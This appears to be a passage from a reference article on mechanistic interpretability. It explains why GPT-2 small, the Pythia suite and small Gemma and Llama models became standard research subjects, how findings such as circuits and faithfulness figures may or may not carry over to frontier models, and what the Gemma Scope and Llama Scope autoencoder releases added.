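# Small open models as the standard subjects of interpretability research, and whether their findings hold in frontier models

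## What interpretability researchers study, and what it means for a finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and computations. This research is needed because the developers of a language model don't write those computations themselves. They design a training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers (called parameters, or weights) that determine what the model does with a text. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, likens the research to recovering source code from a compiled program. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They judge success by whether someone who understands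 a mechanism can use it to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or for some other practical purpose, such as controlling the network.

Most published interpretability work examines a few small models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-2 small, the Pythia suite, and small members of the Gemma and Llama families. The most capable models are far larger, and the leading developers keep their weights private. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if the mechanisms of small models recur in other models, researchers already know something about models they have not studied; otherwise, they face a large, separate effort for every model and task.

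### Inside a language model

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass it through a series of stages called layers. Within the layers, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each token separately. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model's final scores for every possible next token are called logits, and a last step converts them into probabilities.

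The adding is literal. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ performs

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ the output of its MLP. Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can take it apart again and estimate how much a single head contributed to the final scores. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all. Its residual stream holds 768 numbers per token, and each of its MLPs contains 3,072 neurons.

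### Features, circuits and the tests for them

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the values the network computes as it runs). In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model processing the token "dog" may represent the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and "Mr D" appears again some words later. Two attention heads can together predict the next token, "urs". The first records at the earlier "urs" that the token before it was "D", and the second uses that record to raise the score of "urs".

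The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, in which researchers replace a value inside the model with the value from another input to see whether it affects the output. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with the saved one during the run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the location.

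Researchers usually measure the movement with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one (here, Paris minus Rome). This equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Nanda recommends it because it cancels out whatever the two answers share, such as the fact that a place name should come next.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they measure its faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's performance on a task that the circuit reproduces alone. If the full model averages a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone averages 3, the faithfulness is 75%. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) mapped how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a sentence. It treated the model as a graph of components and the circuit as part of that graph, and ran the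 circuit alone by knocking out everything else. It replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with that component's average over similar sentences with unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who and kept the grammar. Zero would have been an arbitrary substitute, and later components may depend on the usual level of earlier ones. A different substitute can give a different percentage, so two faithfulness figures are comparable only if the researchers knocked out components in the same way.

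Attention heads and neurons are often poor units of analysis, though they are convenient because the architecture supplies them. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem. One explanation is that a model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites activations as a sum of a few of them. For instance, an SAE might rewrite the 768 numbers at the token "dog" as a sum of forty features from a dictionary of 25,000, including one that is active on animals.

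A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out when a mechanism appears. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared 16 checkpoints of small Pythia models and found that attention heads that attend to the previous token tend to emerge after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens of text.

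### Why the weights matter

All of these techniques require access to values inside the network. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can, for example, stop the model at its tenth layer and overwrite a number, as often as their hardware allows. Users of a commercial model over the internet can't do this because they get back only text and sometimes a few scores.

Writers on AI auditing call the first situation black-box access and the second white-box access, with gray-box access in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive access to model internals. Developers have given these evaluators at least some access, so a university group with a hypothesis about attention heads is presumably even less likely to see the internals.

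Developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to a model's internals for security reasons as well as commercial secrecy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that anyone who can read a model's activations and gradients can more easily reverse engineer it, and may even recover some of its weights. The paper describes two ways to reduce this risk. Outsiders can query the internals through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or evaluations can take place on the developer's premises.

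Outside researchers gained slightly more access to frontier models in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can ask it to remove details of model architecture, which could limit what readers learn about mechanisms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, which is to analyse model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Both programmes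 are new and are mainly for risk assessment. Until now, research on the internals of a frontier model has mostly come from the company that built it, and outsiders have been unable to repeat the experiments.

### Four levels of carrying over

Interpretability researchers call this question universality, which Nanda defines as the hypothesis that the same circuits will show up in different models. Nanda's moderate version is that there is some best way to do a given task with a given architecture and kind of data, and that similar models tend to converge on it. The bold version, which Nanda thinks is probably false, is that a limited family of circuits reflects deep principles of how neural networks learn.

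Either way, "the same circuit" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another. The cases in later sections therefore use a scheme of four levels. It is this reference's own, and the field has no agreed equivalent. A finding carries over from one model to another if, in the second model:

1. the method works, meaning that the technique runs and gives a result that a researcher can interpret;
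2. the same kind of component or feature exists;
3. the same explanation holds, meaning that the components do the same job, work together in the same way, and the behaviour depends on them;
4. the same numbers hold, such as the faithfulness of the circuit, the size of an effect or the point in training at which a component appears.

These can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, that researchers study how a small model closes brackets in computer code. Using patching, they trace the behavior to three attention heads in the late layers. Each head attends to the most recent open bracket and copies its type forward. Together, the three heads reproduce 90% of the model's logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one.

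The researchers then study a model fifty times the size. Patching works there too and identifies a manageable number of places that matter (level one). A search through the attention patterns finds heads that attend to the most recent open bracket (level two). But when the researchers knock those heads out, the larger model still closes brackets correctly. Further patching shows that it relies on a group of MLPs in the middle layers, which track how deeply the brackets nest and get their information from different heads. The explanation from the smaller model is wrong for this one, where the bracket heads alone reproduce 15% of the logit difference, compared with 90% in the smaller model. A paper could truthfully report bracket-matching heads in both models, and a hurried reader would wrongly conclude that both close brackets in the same way.

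The levels usually build on each other, though not strictly. Two circuits that work differently can happen to have the same faithfulness. A failure at level one also doesn't settle the other three, because if patching gives only noise in a large model, the circuit may be absent or the tool may be too imprecise to find it.

The nearest published alternative is Trott's list of five respects in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another: its function, its position in the network, when it develops during training, its relations to other components, and the region of weight space it occupies. Corresponding mechanisms must at least share a function. Position is hard to compare because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so "layer 3, head 1" in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Roughly, function falls under level two above, relations under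 level three, and position and timing under level four. Trott's list covers only mechanisms, whereas several of the cases below are mainly about whether a method still works.

Trott's experiment also gives a modest example of a finding that carries over only in part. It covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each in nine versions that differed only in their random starting point. For every head, Trott computed the average share of attention that went to the preceding token. Heads that specialise in this developed on a similar schedule across versions and sizes, but their position in the network varied considerably more. The larger models developed them earlier and more sharply, and to a higher peak. So the timing shifted with size even among very small models from one family, trained on the same data. Trott adds that an attention pattern is necessary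 but not sufficient evidence of what a head does, and the same caution applies to any level-two claim that rests on attention patterns alone.

### "Larger" and "frontier"

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, according to its Hugging Face model card. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model discussed in a later case, has 70 billion, about 560 times as many. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years.

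OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts for their current leading models. Some figures are available for other large models. *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (Jin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk announced a model with 2 trillion parameters in July 2026. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives 2.8 trillion for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and repeats a rumour of 10 trillion for GPT-6, but its numbers deserve some caution because it also attributes one of Anthropic's models to OpenAI.

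If size were all that mattered, a test at 70 billion parameters would be worth a lot. Going from GPT-2 small to 70 billion multiplies the size by about 560, and going on from there to a trillion multiplies it by only another 14. A finding that survives the first stretch has covered most of the distance, at least on a scale of ratios. (A test at 7 billion has covered less, and has not left the class of small open models, which for present purposes ends at about 10 billion parameters.)

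A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and capability depends on more than size. Chinchilla's developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and found that a smaller model trained on far more data makes better use of the same computing budget. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Two models of equal size may therefore have learned quite different things, and possibly different ways of doing the same thing.

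Trott describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, all of which can influence the mechanisms it develops. Outsiders know little about any of these for a closed frontier model, so they cannot tell which open model resembles it most. Researchers study the open models they can get, much as psychologists have long relied disproportionately on volunteers who are English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Trott mentions one reason for optimism, the hypothesis that larger models with more training data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If that is right, a 70-billion-parameter model should be a considerably better guide to frontier models than GPT-2 small, though models with similar representations may still have different circuits.

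Which models count as frontier also changes over time. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, less than two months after Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Some cases below involve models that were at the frontier when researchers examined them, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. This report labels those models "frontier at the time" and gives the date. A test in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model counts as a test in a larger open model, not a frontier model, even if the finding held up.

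## Why GPT-2 small became the first standard subject

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four sizes of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. It became the usual subject for circuit research from about 2022, when it was already far behind the best models but was still a step up in size for mechanistic interpretability. Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, saw a gap between detailed accounts of simple behaviour in small models and rough accounts of complicated behaviour in larger ones, and they presented their GPT-2 small circuit as a way to bridge that gap. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, counted it as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in any real model.

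Published parameter counts for GPT-2 small differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) and the Hugging Face model card give 124 million. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives 117 million, the figure in OpenAI's original paper. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives 80 million. That count presumably leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, which has 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 39 million parameters.

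### Free weights and cheap experiments

OpenAI publicly released GPT-2's weights, which it did not do for GPT-3. Several other models were just as freely available, but GPT-2 small also took very little compute to run.

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the hardware that runs it, usually a graphics card (GPU). GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so at 4 bytes each its weights take up about 0.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB even at 2 bytes per parameter, which is commonly used to save memory.

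| Model size | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million (GPT-2 small) | 4 | 0.5 GB |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2 XL) | 4 | 6 GB |
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB |
| 530 billion | 2 | about 1,060 GB |

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit on model size for well-equipped laboratories at about 70 billion parameters. Their data-centre GPUs have 80 GB each, so a model of that size needs at least two. For larger models, researchers must spread the model over several machines and rewrite their experiments to match. The paper introduces a shared service that hosts very large open models and runs other people's experiments on them, but the service came two years after GPT-2 small had become the default.

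Interpretability experiments need many runs, so the compute each run takes matters. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once takes 144 runs for one pair of prompts. Patching each head separately at every token of a 15-token sentence takes 2,160. Each run would need roughly 560 times as much arithmetic in a 70-billion-parameter model, which also has more heads to test.

In a model this small, researchers can sometimes rule out every smaller circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports that none of the 10,440 single heads and pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, passes its threshold for a circuit, so the smallest circuit must have three. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads, so the same guarantee takes much more computation in a large model.

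GPT-2 small was also cheap enough for people without a laboratory to study. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They found that two attention heads are mostly responsible for the completion, and that the finding extends to months and numbers. All of their experiments are in one Colab notebook, a document that runs code on Google's computers through a web browser.

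### English good enough for real tasks

Even smaller models would have needed less compute, but a model has to perform a task reliably before anyone can explain how it does so. GPT-2 small writes passable English and handles some simple patterns very well. Wang and colleagues chose the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The right name's logit was higher by an average of 3.56, and its average probability was 49%.

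Other researchers found more tasks that GPT-2 small could do. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied sentences about a war that began in a given year, where the model has to complete the end year so that it is later than the start year. Redwood Research publicly asked for more such behaviours because it was considering a large expansion of this work. One of its examples was completing an acronym, as when the model writes "BGA" after "Big Government Agency (".

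These tasks are narrow, and researchers picked them partly because GPT-2 small could do them. The model is much weaker at recalling facts. *Model Selection Guide*, a personal guide for newcomers, recommends GPT-2 small for learning the basics and for quick prototypes, but suggests a model of at least 2.8 billion parameters for studying factual recall.

### TransformerLens and the newcomers it brought in

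Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In its documentation, he says he tried independent research and became extremely frustrated with the open-source tools. Good software existed for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals. Anthropic had an internal tool for this, Garcon, and Nanda modelled his library's main features on it.

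The library loads an open model and lets the user save any of its internal activations, or add functions that edit, remove or replace them while the model runs. Activation patching therefore takes only a few lines of code. Nanda said he wanted to keep the gap between an idea for an experiment and its result as small as possible, and he names "extremely short feedback loops" as one of the pleasures of the field. A model that runs in a fraction of a second suits that aim far better than one that needs a cluster.

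Neel Nanda described TransformerLens as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models", and its main demonstration uses GPT-2 small. It also has a tutorial that teaches the standard methods on the Redwood name task, with code that readers can copy into their own projects. Wang and colleagues had released their code for that task in a version of EasyTransformer, so a newcomer could start from a working copy of the field's best-known experiment.

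Nanda also published a long list of open problems. A community table lists each problem's difficulty, existing work on it, who is working on it and whether they want help. Universities also took up the model. A Heidelberg course on mechanistic interpretability has a unit on it, *GPT-2 small* (Riemenschneider, 2024).

TransformerLens isn't limited to GPT-2, however. Its demonstration notebook lists more than 40 models that load in the same way, so switching models takes little more than changing a name in the code. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used the library to repeat an earlier study on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and then extend it to Llama 3.1 8B. TransformerLens explains why so many people could study GPT-2 small, but it also made switching easy, so they must have had another reason to keep using GPT-2 small.

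### The pull of known answers

A likely reason is that researchers could check new methods against earlier results on GPT-2 small. Anyone who invents a method for finding circuits or features needs to know whether its output is right. For most models nobody knows the right answer, but researchers thought they knew it for at least one task in GPT-2 small.

Nanda gives several examples in his 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Conmy and colleagues automated the kind of search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Makelov, Lange and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every head and layer of the known circuit. They knew roughly which features to expect (the names and their positions), so they could build a reference dictionary from them and score the autoencoders against it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and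 colleagues used autoencoders to distinguish the roles of two heads in the same layer, and then roughly gauged the role of every head in the model.

Wang and colleagues had noticed that a few heads, including head 7 in layer 10, lower the score of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) devoted almost all of *Copy Suppression* to this head and found that it lowers a token's score when earlier layers already predict that token and it has appeared before in the text.

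Each such result gave the next researcher another reason to use the same model. But the reference answer may be incomplete. Nanda notes that the circuit might also use unlisted features, such as the gender of the names, and a method that correctly found one could score badly. Methods that researchers repeatedly tune on one circuit in one model may also overfit to that circuit.

### How much of the research used GPT-2 small

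Nobody appears to have published a count of mechanistic interpretability papers by model. The nearest substitute is a survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. They examined the 184 works, out of 411 cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research, that reported experiments on the internals of open models. For each paper, they recorded the largest open model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40%, although much better open models were available.

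GPT-2 small belongs to that weak group, but so do the Pythia models and some considerably larger models of the period. The survey also counts a paper that studied GPT-2 small alongside a larger model only under the larger one, some of its scores are estimates from similar models, and its sample depends on what one review cited. It supports the claim that most researchers worked on weak models, but it doesn't show what share of them used GPT-2 small.

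*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) counts results by model in a neighbouring field. It reviews 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on syntactic knowledge in language models. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, accounts for 30% of the results. BERT, GPT-2 and two BERT variants, RoBERTa and mBERT, together account for 62%. All BERT variants together make up 58%, so GPT-2's share is between about 4% and 30%, a range too wide to be of much use. Only 140 of the papers examine mechanisms, and the mix of models may be different in the rest of mechanistic interpretability.

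In their review, Graichen and colleagues say research concentrated on BERT because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions. Much the same reasons apply to GPT-2 small, which suggests that researchers readily settle on the first adequate model and then keep using it.

### Removing layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model

Researchers kept using GPT-2 after much better open models became available. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) studies the GPT-2 family because of its "ubiquity in the interpretability community". A version appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

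Layer normalisation is a step that rescales a token's vector before each attention layer, before each MLP and before the final scores:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the model harder to interpret. The residual stream is a sum, but $\sigma$ depends on everything in the sum, so changing one head's output alters the effect of all the others. Researchers usually treat $\sigma$ as constant and accept the error.

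Baroni and colleagues replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average and trained the model a little further so that it could adapt. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so they removed the normalisation steps one at a time. The table gives the loss before and after these changes on a filtered version of the Pile, a public collection of text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

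| Model | Further training steps | Original loss | Loss without layer normalisation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

A loss increase of 0.086 means the model gives the right token about 8% less probability, as a geometric average. For GPT-2 XL the reduction is about 2.5%. On the unfiltered Pile, however, altering the XL model raised its average loss from 2.4 to 130. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a few texts on which the model was extremely overconfident must account for nearly all of the increase.

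The alteration improved one interpretability method but not another. Direct logit attribution, which estimates a head's direct contribution to the final scores, was off by 49% on average in the original GPT-2 small and exact in the altered version. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, became no more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts from the Redwood name task and concluded that its errors probably come from other parts of the network. They also found that three neurons that regulate confidence in GPT-2 Medium had no effect after the alteration. The altered models are all overconfident, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them in place of the originals.

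The work also shows that a result from GPT-2 small can easily fail to extend to larger models in the same family. An early version of the procedure worked on GPT-2 small, but it worked on the larger GPT-2 models only after the researchers added a penalty that kept the sizes of the vectors even. The 2025 version concludes that layer normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models do not need it after training. This narrower claim is safer because GPT-2 XL, at 1.5 billion parameters, is still a small model.

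### The drawbacks, and how users of the model answered them

Users of GPT-2 small knew its defects from early on. Its architecture is dated. For example, it marks word order by adding a learned vector for each position, whereas Llama and Gemma models rotate vectors inside the attention heads. OpenAI described the 40 GB of web text used to train the model but never released it, so outside researchers can't check how often the model saw a given sentence. GPT-2 also has no chat training. It continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests, so researchers had to study those behaviours in other models.

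Retraining has partly solved the data problem. Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) trained five models of the same design on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's dataset, each from a different known random starting point. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compares all five with the original. At its stricter threshold, the smallest circuit has two or three heads in the retrained models and four in OpenAI's, although the search that found the four-head circuit covered only a limited pool of heads. So the numbers (level four in the scheme above) can vary even between models of the same size and design.

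GPT-2 small's limited capability is harder to fix. *MIB* includes the model because researchers have studied it so much, but warns that it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

The usual defence of GPT-2 small compares it to a laboratory animal. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of language learning, calls GPT-2 small models the field's "guinea pigs or white mice". It argues that the model is open, easy to control, and usefully weak, since a stronger model could simply memorise the experiment's artificial languages. Those are good reasons to use it in that experiment. The paper's claim that results from GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models because they share an architecture is much less convincing, since training data and capability also affect which mechanisms a model develops.

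Wang and colleagues presented their circuit only as evidence that a detailed account of a large model was feasible, and as a starting point for work on larger models and harder tasks. By 2024 Nanda thought the field had learned most of what it could from such studies. In his reading list, he saw little value in more manual work of this kind on small models, but remained keen on circuit research on real-world tasks, especially in larger models.

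## Why Pythia and the small Gemma and Llama models joined it

OpenAI released only the finished weights of GPT-2 small, so nobody can trace how its mechanisms formed during training. It also has no chat version, which researchers would need to study refusals. They turned to other small models for both purposes. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built the Pythia suite in 2023 for research on training. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models offered newer designs and chat versions. From 2024, researchers could also download full sets of sparse autoencoders for these models, which few university groups could afford to make themselves.

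### The design of the Pythia suite

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) argue that a suite of models for scientific work needs public weights and data, a record of which data each model had been trained on by any point in training, and a consistent design across sizes. They found that no existing suite met all these conditions. GPT-2 came with one checkpoint per model. OPT, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, had as few as two for some sizes, and even GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI suite, had only 30.

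EleutherAI trained Pythia models in eight sizes, each once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, which makes 16 models. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order.

| Model | Parameters outside the token tables | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 8 | 512 |
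| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 8 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 16 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 40 | 5,120 |

The token tables turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores. They take up nearly three quarters of the smallest model, so Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out when comparing sizes. Without them, the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest. The 160M model has the same number of layers and heads and the same residual stream width as GPT-2 small, so it is the closest match to GPT-2 small among models whose training history is known.

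Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Training lasted 143,000 steps:

$$143{,}000 \times 2{,}097{,}152 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000$$

Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens by Pythia's count, so the models trained on it used about nine-tenths of the text. The version without duplicates has 207 billion, so the models trained on that version went through it nearly one and a half times.

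EleutherAI saved each Pythia model before training began and then after every 1,000 steps, which gives 144 evenly spaced checkpoints. It added ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, for a total of 154 per model and 2,464 across the 16 models. Some mechanisms, such as the previous-token heads that Trott tracked, form quickly, and without the ten early checkpoints researchers would have nothing to examine between the untrained model and step 1,000.

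EleutherAI also released a script that rebuilds the exact batches the models trained on. For example, a researcher can print the training text from step 40,000 and compare the checkpoints saved before and after that step.

### Questions that Pythia can answer

The most direct use of the checkpoints is to find out when a component appears during training. All eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference in timing between two sizes can't come from the data. It could still come from the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) rather than from size, because EleutherAI set that rate about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

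Researchers can also test whether the number of times a name or fact appeared in the training text before a given checkpoint predicts how accurately the model answers questions about it. Researchers outside OpenAI can't do this for GPT-2 small.

Pythia also allows controlled experiments on the training data. Biderman and colleagues took a checkpoint with 7% of training left, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and reran the rest of the training. At all four sizes they tried, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the retrained models scored lower on tests of gender bias. The rest of the text and its order stayed the same, so the pronouns must account for the difference. They also tested whether models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training, and found that the order made little difference. Both experiments measured only the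 models' outputs, but researchers studying mechanisms can use the same design and examine the retrained model's internals.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used one layout at all sizes, although common advice held that it harms models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. In GPT-2, each layer's attention heads run first and its MLP then reads their output. In Pythia both run at once. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out normalisation, the MLP's output is

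$$f_i^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\!\left(h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l}\right) \ \text{in GPT-2}, \qquad f_i^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\!\left(h_i^{l-1}\right) \ \text{in Pythia.}$$

The Pythia team was surprised that its models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. But Pythia's layout, which runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, does affect circuits. If an attention head fetches a piece of information and an MLP then processes it, GPT-2 can do both in one layer, while Pythia needs at least two. Such a circuit can't have quite the same arrangement in both models, even if its components do the same jobs.

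### What the Gemma and Llama models added

Neither Google nor Meta has published the training text or a full set of checkpoints for their small Gemma and Llama models, so these models are of little use for the questions Pythia was built to answer. They appeal to researchers because they resemble the models people use. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) complain that interpretability research had remained somewhat disconnected from "industrial-scale language models", and they chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was so widely used.

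Both families include chat versions, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Pythia and GPT-2 small have no chat versions. Researchers can use a chat model to study how it refuses requests, how jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) work, and whether its written reasoning matches its internal computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lists all three as uses for its tools. Researchers can also compare the base model with the chat version to see what the extra training changed.

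Many other open models with chat versions also had these advantages. The free dictionaries gave researchers more reason to choose Gemma and Llama.

### Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take far more resources than activation patching, which needs only a model and some prompts, because researchers must train a second network for every point in the model they want to examine. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind report collecting activations over 4 to 16 billion tokens of text for each SAE. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 110 terabytes, and the whole project stored roughly 200 times as much. The project used computation equal to more than 20% of that used to train GPT-3.

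Earlier sparse autoencoder (SAE) projects on modern models had mostly covered one layer, and the largest had examined Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, whose weights outsiders can't download. Lieberum and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to trace circuits through a whole model. That requires SAEs at every layer, which few groups outside industry could train.

Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each layer has SAEs at three sites (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) in two dictionary sizes, which makes 68 × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs. A few layers have additional sizes, up to about a million features. Most of these SAEs come in several levels of sparsity (the number of features active at once), and counting each level separately gives more than 2,000. Gemma Scope covers only three layers of Gemma 2 27B and three of the chat-tuned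 9B.

Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, followed two months later from a group led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. It has dictionaries of two widths at four points in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 256 dictionaries and about 21 million features. At the fourth point the dictionaries are transcoders, relatives of SAEs that take an MLP's input and predict its output using a few features from a large dictionary. The group trained on SlimPajama, a public text collection, whereas Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma's training data.

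Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The five sizes have 188 layers in total. With two versions of each model, three sites per layer, two widths and two levels of sparsity, the main set works out at 4,512 SAEs. The suite also includes transcoders for every layer and some dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind said it had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters, and that it knew of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

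| Suite | Date | Models covered at every layer | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | More than 400, or 2,000 counting levels of sparsity |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | About 4,500 SAEs in the main set, counting levels of sparsity, plus transcoders |

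Other developers released smaller sets of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For example, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offered SAEs for two Llama models, though the 70B model is far larger than a small open model.

### Why a free dictionary decides the choice of model

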